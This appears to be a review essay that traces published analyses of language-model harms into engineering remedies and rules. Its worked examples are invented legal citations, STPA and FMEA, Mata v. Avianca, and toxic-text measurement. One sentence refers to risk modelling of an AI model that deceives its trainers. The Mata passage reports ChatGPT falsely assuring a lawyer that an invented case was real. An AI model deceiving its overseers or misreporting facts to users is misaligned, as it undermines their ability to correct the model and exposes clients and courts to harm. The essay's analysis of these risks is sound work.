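# From lists of language-model harms to engineering fixes and rules

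## What broad harm analyses say and what they leave undecided

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2021 researchers have published long papers that survey the harms these models cause or may cause, from abusive language to the leaking of private data. These broad harm analyses do not provide a fix for each harm. Developers and legislators who want to act on an analysis still have to pick a harm, find a way to measure it, choose a change and decide who must make it.

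Two early analyses provided much of the groundwork. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) questioned the race to build ever larger models. Later that year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), by a group based mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted 21 risks into six areas. The group published a shorter revision the next year, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022).

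### How a language model works, and four terms

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models build up the probability of a sequence w₁, …, wₙ one token at a time:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. To write text, a program draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

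Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves, often by having people rate its answers and making the kinds of answer that were rated well more likely. Models and their pretraining collections grew fast in the years before the two analyses. Bender and colleagues report that Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text in 2019, while Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes in 2021.

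Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, and rewards truth only where that text is true. A model can therefore produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", which have nearly the same word pattern but opposite truth values.

People who write about such failures often use "harm", "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish them. If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a painkiller, the hazard is the state of the system, which will state a wrong dose under some conditions. Harm is damage to an identifiable person, group or public good, in this case to somebody who takes that dose. Risk is the possibility of that harm, judged by its likelihood and severity. A remedy is a specific change to the engineering, a company's procedures or the law that is meant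 to reduce the harm. Risk managers usually call this a mitigation, and they call the risk that remains afterwards the residual risk.

### The argument about scale, data and accountability

Bender and colleagues begin with the energy and money spent on language models. They cite an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate covers neural architecture search, an automated trial of many model designs, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. Training BERT once, without tuning, took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. Their more durable point is that people in the Maldives and in flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate, while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

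"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" disputes the assumption that a dataset as large as the web must represent everybody. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrows the data further. The makers of one widely used dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but the paper argues that it also removes pages from sites that gay and transgender people run for themselves. Developers who gather text this way build up what the paper calls "documentation debt", meaning that the dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then trace a bad output to its source or hold anyone to account for it.

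The best-known argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns how people read generated text. Readers form a picture of who wrote the words and what that person meant, even when no writer with an intention stands behind them. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins up word forms by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance) without reference to meaning. It warns that fluent text can therefore enter a conversation with no person or organisation accountable for it. In its most concrete example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper extrapolates from this short machine-translated phrase to the longer passages that large models produce.

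The argument about accountability does not depend on the paper's more disputed claim that language models understand nothing. A reader who follows a wrong painkiller dose comes to harm whether or not the model understands painkillers, and the question of who answers for that harm remains. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay critical of how people use the phrase "stochastic parrots", similarly argues that the phrase covers several distinct claims, and that people keep using it after others have refuted some of them.

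The recommendations come near the end of the paper, and most of them address researchers:

- Weigh the energy and financial costs before starting a project, and count efficiency when judging a model.
- Budget for documentation, and collect only as much data as that budget can document thoroughly.
- Run a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works back to the causes.
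- Find out early whom the system could hurt, including people who will never use it, and involve them in the design. (A body of methods called value sensitive design serves this purpose.)
- Spend less effort on higher benchmark scores and more on how models achieve them.
- Consider whether watermarks, hidden signals that make generated text detectable, or regulation could limit the harms of models worth keeping.

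These suggestions vary widely in how ready they are to be carried out. The advice on documentation is nearly a working rule, since it ties the size of a dataset to a budget. A passage on speech recognition raises watermarks and regulation in one question each, but gives no design for the watermark and no draft of the rule.

### Six areas of risk

Weidinger and colleagues aimed to make the list more systematic. They held workshops at DeepMind, surveyed the literature in several disciplines, and recorded the mechanism that produces each group of risks. The table uses the area names from the 2022 revision. "Information hazards" is an established term for harm from true information, and is narrower than "hazard" as defined above.

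| Risk area | How the risk arises | Example the authors class as observed | Example they class as anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language in its training text | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases | None |
| Information hazards | Private or sensitive facts are in the training text, or the model can infer them | GPT-2 gave out phone numbers and email addresses | Correct guesses about a user's private traits |
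| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false statements | Bad medical or legal advice | None |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm on purpose | Cheaper disinformation | Personalised fraud, help with malicious code |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with a system that seems human | Assistants presented as female, which reinforces a stereotype | Over-reliance, manipulation, disclosure of secrets |
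| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Wide use spreads costs and benefits unevenly | Energy use | Worse jobs, loss of income for artists |

In the 2022 definition, a risk is "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if it has not yet appeared in them but is considered likely enough to deserve attention. About half of the entries in the revision are anticipated risks, including almost everything about conversation between people and chatbots.

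The labels grade evidence rather than severity. They also go out of date quickly, and the group did its original work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. "Observed" often means that somebody has seen the hazard, not the harm itself. The main evidence for dangerous medical advice is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it answered "I think you should". The test showed that the model could produce such an answer, but not how often real patients would get one or what they would do next.

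Later claims that the warnings came true need the same care. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event page from the research institute Gebru founded, says that many of the harms in the 2021 paper, "and more", have since occurred. One of its examples, an engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient, fits the paper's account of readers well. The other, the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content, concerns the labour of building models, which Weidinger and colleagues expressly left out of their taxonomy.

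### Why an item on the list does not determine a remedy

Medical advice is a good test case because the harm is easy to picture and nobody disputes that it is bad. Weidinger and colleagues mention several possible responses to misinformation. A developer could have the model retrieve facts from a separate store of documents, cite sources, or return a blank answer to questions in sensitive fields. They doubt that larger models alone would solve the problem. These points are useful to an engineer, but they leave four questions open.

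One open question is who should act. The candidates include the company that trains the model, the company that builds a health service on it, the clinic that buys the service and the regulator of medical products. The authors place much of the responsibility on those who train models, because few others have the access and skill to study the models and because research can reach the market quickly. But they largely confine their analysis to "raw" models and exclude risks that depend on a specific application, and much medical use happens through such applications.

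Broad harm analyses also leave open the stage at which a developer should intervene. The developer could improve the medical text before pretraining, train the model afterwards to decline to answer, or check each answer before the user sees it. Another option is retrieval, which requires a different architecture. An on-screen warning requires no such change, but it probably does less to prevent harm.

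Someone must then decide what counts as success. Counting false statements gives a wrong date in the history of medicine the same weight as a dose that is ten times too high. Weighting the statements by severity requires doctors to assign the weights, and counting injured patients requires data that developers seldom have. Weidinger and colleagues ask who gets to decide when a model is "safe enough". They suggest stricter thresholds where the stakes are higher, but do not set any themselves. They also accept that adequate assurance may be impossible for some uses, and say that people should not use the model in those cases.

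A remedy's drawbacks may be the hardest of the four to assess. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of dosage questions wrong, and its developer makes it refuse all dosage questions. The chatbot no longer gives wrong doses, but people still want answers. If they turn to an online forum that is wrong 5% of the time, the refusal more than doubles the number of wrong doses. If they call a pharmacist who is wrong 0.1% of the time, it cuts the number by 95%. Whether the refusal helps or hurts depends on where users go instead and how accurate those sources are, which no analysis of the model can show.

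### The dispute over benefits

A chatbot's refusals are a loss only because its correct answers are useful, and critics of the 2021 paper said it ignored such benefits. *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (Lissack, 2021) made this criticism most fully. Lissack, a philosopher of science who had publicly supported Gebru's departure from Google, read a draft that circulated in December 2020. He credited the paper with raising real questions about size, benchmark scores and a public that mistakes fluency for thought. But he called it advocacy in the form of research. He argued that it relied on hidden presuppositions, of which he listed twelve, and recited harms "as if benefits did not matter". For instance, he objected that it gave the environmental impact of training without saying how often models are trained or what each training run produces. He also pointed out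 that curation has drawbacks, because a hand-picked collection works badly when something unexpected comes up, and someone has to be trusted to choose what goes in it.

Part of this criticism does not hold for the published version. It discusses automatic captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which better language models had helped to improve, and explicitly asks whether a retreat from large models would sacrifice that benefit. It also calls on researchers to consider whether benefits outweigh risks. Still, captioning is the only benefit it examines at any length, and it never tries to weigh benefits against risks in general. Lissack had a point about labels, which Bender (2022) effectively grants in a set of lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The slides describe the work as a "survey/position paper" with no new data analysis or experiments.

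The best reply is in the same slides, where Bender asks whether large language models are "in fact the only way to get these benefits". If a smaller or more specialised system can caption speech as well, captions do not count in favour of the large model. Only the large model's extra benefit over the best alternative counts, and anyone who proposes to build it is well placed to demonstrate that benefit. Bender and colleagues add that risks and benefits fall on different people, so the result might be unfair even if the total benefits outweighed the total risks. But I find no estimate of the extra benefit in either source, and a regulator needs one to choose between a ban, a limit and a warning. Weidinger and colleagues avoid the dispute by stating that they do not discuss beneficial uses and that a full ethical evaluation would have to.

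Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of *Stochastic Parrots* but objected to its focus on model size. Goldberg argued that small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs, so a debate about size may lead people to think small models are safe. The objection affects the choice of remedy, because problems caused by size call for an end to growth, while those caused by poor data call for choosing and documenting the data better. Goldberg went too far in writing that none of the paper's concerns are about size. Documentation debt grows with the dataset, and *Stochastic Parrots* cites evidence that larger models reveal personal information from their training text more readily than smaller ones.

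Goldberg also complained that the paper was politically one-sided because it did not acknowledge that some users want a model of language as people really use it, including slurs, if only to detect abuse. One reader commented under the essay that researchers who assume "bigger is better" never have to declare their assumption either. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should remove slurs from the model or only from particular products.

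Five years later, the phrase was in use well beyond the paper. Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it that year. Bender also discussed it with the magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to a short news summary, AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that she had never meant the phrase as a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text, and that the paper also dealt with environmental costs, bias, data collection and the risks of scale. The summary is second-hand, but the 2021 text supports it: Bender and colleagues distinguish language models "used as stochastic parrots" from the same models inside speech recognition, and propose to limit the first use while preserving the second.

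### Crediting a critique with a change

In September 2022, Bender considered what had changed since the paper. She answered "No" to whether the development of large models had slowed down, and "Yes, but…" to whether documentation of data and models had become more mainstream. Later practice can easily match a recommendation without being caused by it. Bender and colleagues had themselves pointed researchers to documentation frameworks that already existed, so some developers may have been following those.

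This report sorts such cases into three grades by the strength of the evidence. In documented influence, the developer or lawmaker attributes the change to the critique, or the records of the change cite it. In plausible influence, the change fits the critique in content and timing, but no record connects them. In independent development, the evidence points to another cause, such as a plan that predates the critique or a separate commercial reason.

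Weidinger and colleagues quote the 2021 paper on phrases such as "women doctors" and refer readers to it for the environmental impact of training. These citations document its influence on a taxonomy written largely by DeepMind's own researchers, but they are not evidence that DeepMind changed a model in response. Claims of influence on energy use need even more caution, because companies pay for their electricity and have reason to save it whatever their critics write. Lissack was already citing forecasts of large efficiency gains in January 2021, before the final paper appeared at its conference. The paper's influence on a more efficient model released the following year would be documented only if a record linked that model to the critique.

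## Specifying a harm and finding where to intervene

"Misinformation harms" is one of the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, and it is too broad to fix directly. Before choosing a remedy, an analyst has to specify what the system does, what people then do with its output, and who ends up worse off as a result. Each link in this causal chain is a possible point of intervention.

Suppose a company sells lawyers a chatbot for legal research. Lawyers in common-law countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and the chatbot sometimes cites a decision that no court made. This example is simple enough to analyze with several methods, and American courts have already dealt with real cases of it.

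### Which behaviour, harmful to whom, how and why

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It compared each paper's reasons for worrying about bias with the measurement or fix proposed, and the two often did not match. About 16% of the papers gave vague reasons or none. Another 32% gave no apparent moral reason and often treated bias as a problem of system performance. Although 21% of the papers cited unfair allocation of jobs, credit or other resources as a concern, only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

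Part of the trouble was that researchers used one term for several behaviours. "Racial bias" could mean that word representations place African American names close to unpleasant words, or that abuse filters rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first concerns how text portrays people, while the second penalises people for how they write, so a fix for one may do nothing for the other. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

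Those questions divide "misinformation" into more specific errors. The assistant may cite a decision that does not exist, cite a real decision for something the judge never held, or leave out a real decision that goes against the client. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) counts omissions as factual errors if a competent expert would consider the missing facts necessary for the task, so by its definition an answer can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

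The people at risk include the client, who may lose a good claim, and the opposing lawyers, who spend hours looking for a decision that doesn't exist. The harm reaches them only if a lawyer relies on the false citation. It is wrong for two reasons: clients pay for legal advice because they cannot check it, and courts settle people's rights partly on what lawyers tell them. The choice between these reasons affects what counts as a harm. A false citation that the lawyer catches before filing harms nobody if the wrong lies only in misleading the court, but if it also lies in wasting the client's money, two billed hours of checking are already a harm.

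### Tying the risk to one application

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, propose a short form for recording such an account. They consider taxonomies too broad for assessing a particular product, and model cards (standard descriptions of a single model) too narrow, because many models share the same risks. A risk card describes one risk, which assessors can then test in any application where it matters. A card for the legal assistant might look like this:

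| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Invented legal citation |
| Description | The assistant cites a court decision that does not exist |
| Category | Material harm from false information, in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy |
| Who is at risk, and of what | Lawyer who files the text: legal and financial harm. Provider: legal harm and damage to reputation |
| Evidence | Court rulings that penalise lawyers for filing invented cases |
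| Actions needed for harm | A lawyer believes the citation, puts it in a document and files it without looking up the decision |
| Sample prompt | A request for decisions that support an argument no court has accepted |

The field that lists the actions needed for harm is the most useful for finding remedies, because somebody could interrupt each of those actions. It also shows when the risk is absent, as when the same invented decision appears in a courtroom novel.

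The assessors then define the application and the exact model version, select the relevant cards and try by hand to produce the harmful output. They record which prompts succeeded, which failed and how many they tried. Derczynski and colleagues want assessors who know the subject well and are as independent of the provider as possible. They prefer manual work because automatic classifiers miss things and go out of date. Some classifiers, for instance, marked every message containing "toot" as profane, and people noticed the mistake when they applied these classifiers to the social network Mastodon.

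The cards record who would be harmed and how, but have no field for how likely the harm is. Ten invented cases in 50 hostile prompts are weak evidence of how often a lawyer with an ordinary question will get one. Derczynski and colleagues also concede that "documentation != mitigation", meaning that a company can fill in every card without changing anything.

### Imagining the failure and the people it reaches

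A risk card needs evidence of harm or a realistic scenario, and Derczynski and colleagues left unsubstantiated risks out of their starter set. A team that relied on that set would prepare mainly for failures that others had already documented. Pre-mortems can help it prepare for failures that haven't been documented. Bender and colleagues recommend them in *Stochastic Parrots*, partly because they draw attention to a system's worst performance, whereas researchers tend to report averages or their best examples.

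The team behind the legal assistant might start by imagining that, eighteen months after launch, a judge has fined a customer for citing three decisions that do not exist. Each team member then writes down how it happened. An engineer writes that the search found nothing and the model answered anyway. A designer writes that real and invented citations looked identical on the screen. A former litigator writes that the brief was due at midnight, and someone from sales admits that the company promised lawyers trustworthy citations in its brochure.

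These causes call for different remedies, and the exercise offers no way to rank them. But it pushes people to consider alternatives to the product, such as a search engine that finds decisions and leaves the writing to the lawyer.

Everyone in that room works for the provider, and the client is easy to forget. The client also doesn't fit well into the risk cards. Derczynski and colleagues list providers, developers, readers, publishers and groups that the text describes, but a client may never read the brief. Value sensitive design addresses this by separating direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by other people's use of it. Designers work with both groups to identify their values, for instance through panels of people with first-hand experience, and then try to build a system that supports those values.

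The assistant's direct stakeholders are lawyers, their staff and people who represent themselves in court. The indirect stakeholders include clients, opposing parties and judges, including any judge whose name the model attaches to a fictitious opinion. Their values conflict. For example, a lawyer who reads every cited decision protects the client but charges for the time. A professional duty to check citations binds only lawyers. People who represent themselves may have no subscription to a legal database, so they would gain more from a check built into the tool.

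Bender and colleagues want developers to do this work early, before they are too committed to an idea to change it. Value sensitive design works well for identifying people a design has neglected, but the team still needs to know which decision would allow the harm and who would make it.

### Tracing control through the whole system

Safety engineers developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to answer that kind of question. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. The method is based on an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another, as well as on whether each part works.

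*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the idea with a spacecraft. As its landing legs unfolded, vibration produced a false signal that it had touched down. The computer treated the signal as true and correctly followed its instructions to shut off the thrusters, and the craft crashed. According to slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, the shutdown happened 40 metres above the surface.

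The analysis has four steps, and the first is to list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to avoid, and INCOSE's definition includes damaged reputations and legal entanglements. According to a guide from Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, a loss should not name a component or a cause. The loss should therefore be written as "the client loses a valid claim" rather than "the chatbot misleads the client". A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. The main hazard here is that a brief relying on a false citation is before a court.

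Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. Controllers send control actions downwards and receive feedback from below. Each controller also has a process model, its beliefs about what it controls. In the legal example, courts set rules for lawyers, lawyers direct the assistant and decide what to file, and the provider designs the assistant. Feedback includes search results, objections from the other side and complaints to the provider.

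In the third step, the analyst goes through the control actions and looks for ways each could cause a hazard. A controller can cause one by taking the action, failing to take it, taking it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, the analyst works out scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely and turns them into safety constraints, which VTT, a Finnish research institute, says must be enforced to prevent hazards and losses. The table shows one unsafe action for each controller in the example, with a constraint and a remedy.

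| Controller | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives a citation when the search has found no matching decision | The assistant cites only decisions it has retrieved | Retrieval from a database of real decisions, with no answer if the search fails |
| Citation checker | Passes a citation after matching only the parties' names | Each citation matches a record by name, court, date and quoted passage | Automatic check before the answer appears |
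| Interface | Shows unchecked citations in the same style as checked ones | Lawyers can see which citations still need checking | Warning beside the citation and a link to the decision |
| Lawyer | Signs the brief before reading the decisions | Whoever signs has read every decision in the brief | Professional duty, backed by penalties |
| Court | Demands copies of the decisions only after relying on the brief | The court learns of a false citation before it rules | Rule requiring copies or a signed certificate with each filing |

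The scenarios behind the lawyer's row matter most for choosing a remedy. A lawyer who knows that the assistant invents cases but has no time to check needs a faster check or a later deadline. A lawyer who believes the assistant is a search engine has a false process model, like the spacecraft's computer. If this lawyer asks the assistant whether a case is real and it answers yes, the feedback comes from the same faulty source as the error. A general warning at the bottom of the screen will probably not outweigh that answer.

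*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into problem formulation, dataset, model design, training, evaluation, and use and monitoring. These stages are convenient places for a developer to look, but a list of them would have missed part of this table, because the duty to read a decision and the filing rule belong to the lawyer and the court, respectively.

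### Ranking the failures of single parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older, with uses in military technology from the 1940s. An analyst lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process and notes how each could fail. Each failure mode then gets three scores from 1 to 10: severity of the effect, likelihood of occurrence, and difficulty of detection, where 10 means that the existing controls are least likely to catch it. Their product is the risk priority number:

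risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a team gives an invented case 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and only 2 for detection, because anyone who looks it up will find it missing. The product is 64. A real case that the assistant describes wrongly might get 7, 5 and 8, for a product of 280. Its detection score is higher because the lawyer can find the decision and may have to read all of it to notice the mistake. On these made-up scores, the wrongly described case deserves more of the team's attention than the invented one, even though invented cases make the headlines.

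Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 1 and 4 gets the same priority as a trivial one with scores of 2, 5 and 4. The scores themselves may be guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extension of FMEA to a model that deceives its trainers, and rates the occurrence as low but non-zero. Nearly all of the resulting priority comes from the severity score, so the calculation adds little to the initial judgment that the outcome would be terrible.

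The two methods also look for different things. INCOSE's slides associate FMEA with unreliable but safe systems and STPA with reliable but unsafe ones, though the categories overlap. The citation checker might correctly confirm that a decision exists and show a green tick, which the lawyer takes to mean that the decision supports the argument. No component has failed, so an analyst looking for component failures could easily miss the problem. An analyst using STPA has to ask what the lawyer believes the tick means.

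### Trials on machine-learning systems

Most of the direct evidence comes from studies that share authors. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a text-to-image system that artists use. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, covering how training data is prepared, how models are combined in a product, and how an artist uses that product.

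FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Both lists had 47 entries, but their contents differed. With both methods, the analyst noticed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words or words that particular social groups use. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. No test of the model would find this failure, because it occurs between departments.

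These counts show that the methods generate plausible problems, but not whether they find the right ones. The same person led every analysis, so ideas from one could carry over to the next. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that validation is difficult because analysts are predicting failures that have not happened. A better test would be to give the same system to independent teams, some using a method and some only brainstorming, and compare their lists with later incidents.

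In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three systems: a warning tool for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and text-to-image storyboarding. The basic steps carried over, with some changes. They drew on value sensitive design to identify losses such as privacy and creativity, and they let a component's role depend on its setting. The sepsis tool advises doctors, but it becomes a controller if a hospital orders them to follow its alarms. They also added scenarios in which an update or a new use makes the existing safeguards inadequate. The legal assistant would need such scenarios too, since a new model could invalidate last year's test results.

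The other trials are more specialised. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis, and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved validation errors. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applied a related approach to 26 language-model benchmarks and identified 57 possible failure modes and 196 mitigations. All 26 carried significant risk of misleading their users in at least one respect, so even a team that specifies a harm well can be misled by the benchmark it picks.

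### What happened after Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to the ruling, one of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. The airline's lawyers had reported that they could not find several of the cases, but the plaintiff's side still stood by them. The control structure thus included accurate feedback from the airline's lawyers, but the plaintiff's lawyers relied on ChatGPT's false feedback instead.

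The court put responsibility on the lawyer, relying on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which already made lawyers answerable for what they sign. It found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. In 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 explained how existing professional duties apply to generative AI, including the need to verify its output. Some judges went further. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate too, but decided in 2024 not to adopt a special rule and reminded lawyers of their existing duties.

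This response is narrower than the table of remedies suggests. A fine comes after the false brief has reached the court, so it protects future clients only if other lawyers hear of it and change their habits. A certificate comes earlier, but a lawyer who wrongly trusts the tool may sign it in good faith. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions about invented material in court filings. Penalties clearly had not ended the practice, but it is impossible to tell from the count whether they reduced it, because the number of lawyers using AI was also growing.

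The provider's side of the table looked more promising, but it also had limits. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research in which general-purpose models gave false answers to 58% to 88% of verifiable questions about federal court cases. Specialised research tools from two large legal publishers gave false answers to more than 17% of queries. These figures come from separate studies, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. Developers have also replaced the models since then, so the figures don't show how often an assistant errs now.

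Even so, the figures show why one remedy was not enough at the time. If each query has a 17% chance of a false answer and the errors are independent, a lawyer who makes ten queries has an 84% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.83¹⁰). If half the errors are real cases wrongly described, a checker that catches every non-existent case cuts the risk per query to 8.5%. The chance of at least one error in ten queries is still 59%, so somebody has to read the decisions to catch the wrong descriptions.

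Legal penalties and similar reactions are common after AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues classified 6,893 media-reported entries and found that more than three-quarters mentioned at least one response, such as a restriction, lawsuit, payment or denial, that was missing from an established taxonomy of mitigations. They did not check whether any response worked. They rightly note that denial delays the feedback that courts and regulators need. The lawyers in *Mata* caused such a delay when they defended the cases they had cited.

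### Who is in the room, and models with no fixed use

The results of all these methods depend on who applies them. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. The participants liked the structure, but several worried about whose views would shape the analysis. One ethicist described "imposing an American lens" on products with users around the world, and a product manager said that the right experts are usually outside the team and that bringing them in takes time and money. The participants had no background in safety engineering and gave their first impressions after about five minutes of explanation per method.

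Who takes part affects each method differently. Assessors probing from a risk card will recognise false citations only in legal systems they know. In a pre-mortem, a junior employee may not want to blame the sales brochure in front of the person who wrote it. Value sensitive design can include clients and still leave the provider to decide whose values take priority. In STPA, if nobody draws a court in the diagram, it will not get a remedy. Engineers using FMEA may score severity without having met a client who lost a case. Rismani and colleagues add that neither STPA nor FMEA can settle whether a technology should exist. Their example is software that classifies people by gender, which such an analysis might make only marginally safer.

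General-purpose models pose a different problem, because the analyst needs to know how the model will be used before tracing a harm. Derczynski and colleagues suggest working through the full set of cards when no particular use is in view, and Bender and colleagues recommend examining the likely uses even though nobody can examine them all. In their work on storyboarding, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary and narrowed it to making and publishing a specific image. That is sensible, but at 10 to 12 hours per analysis, covering 100 uses with one method would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours, not counting interviews or repeating the work after an update.

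A provider will therefore have to choose which uses to analyse, and some harm will come from uses it leaves out. The lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT rather than a legal research product, so better retrieval in a specialist tool would not have helped them. The duty to check still applied, because it attaches to the filing, whatever software produced it.

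## Measuring a harm, and how a poor measure spoils the fix: toxic text

It is fairly easy to count how often an assistant invents a court decision, because anyone with a legal database can check whether the decision exists. No database lists which sentences are abusive, so developers who want a model to write fewer of them need another way to score its output. Without a score, they can't tell whether a change helped, which of two changes helped more, or when to stop. They will also adjust the model until the score improves, so a mistake in the score can become a fault in the model.

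Researchers call rude, hateful or threatening language "toxic text". It was one of the first language-model harms to get a widely used measure. Developers' early attempts to improve their models' scores damaged the models in ways the scores did not show.

### When a measure supports a decision

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who test language-model systems for representational harms, in which a system demeans some social groups or fails to recognise them. They call a measure valid if it measures what its users think it measures, reliable if it gives similar results when people use it in similar ways, and actionable if people can act on the results. Counting swearwords is reliable, but it is a much less valid measure of abuse because it counts friends swearing at each other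 and misses politely worded threats.

All 12 had rejected public measures that did not fit their own product closely enough. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. The same person complained that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

A measure is actionable only if a developer would do something different after a high score than after a low one. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Delobelle and colleagues as finding that existing measures often give people too little to act on. Some interviewees also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. This saves time, but a remedy is unlikely to get funding if nobody measures the harm. The interviews had 12 participants and a low response rate, so they cannot show how common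 this practice is.

Measures of social bias can lack validity. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared metrics based on the probabilities a model gives to words with metrics based on whether the model judges that one sentence follows from another. The two kinds correlated very weakly, so a developer could make a model look more or less biased by choosing between them. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) tested ten models on two tasks that involve allocating something scarce. Common metrics, including the average gap between groups, did not reliably capture the disparities in who received it. An average can miss these disparities when, for example, an employer interviews ten applicants out of a thousand. Only the top of the ranking matters, and two groups with the same average score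 can differ greatly there.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test for toxic text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective, an automatic tool that websites use to moderate comments. Perspective estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare, so the team drew 25,000 from each quarter of the probability scale. They used the first half of each of these 100,000 sentences as a prompt. A model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them all.

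Two figures summarise the results. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j for prompt i, then:

expected maximum toxicity = average over all prompts of max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢ₂₅)

toxicity probability = share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more

On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3 did about the same, although it has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the small GPT-2 model tested.

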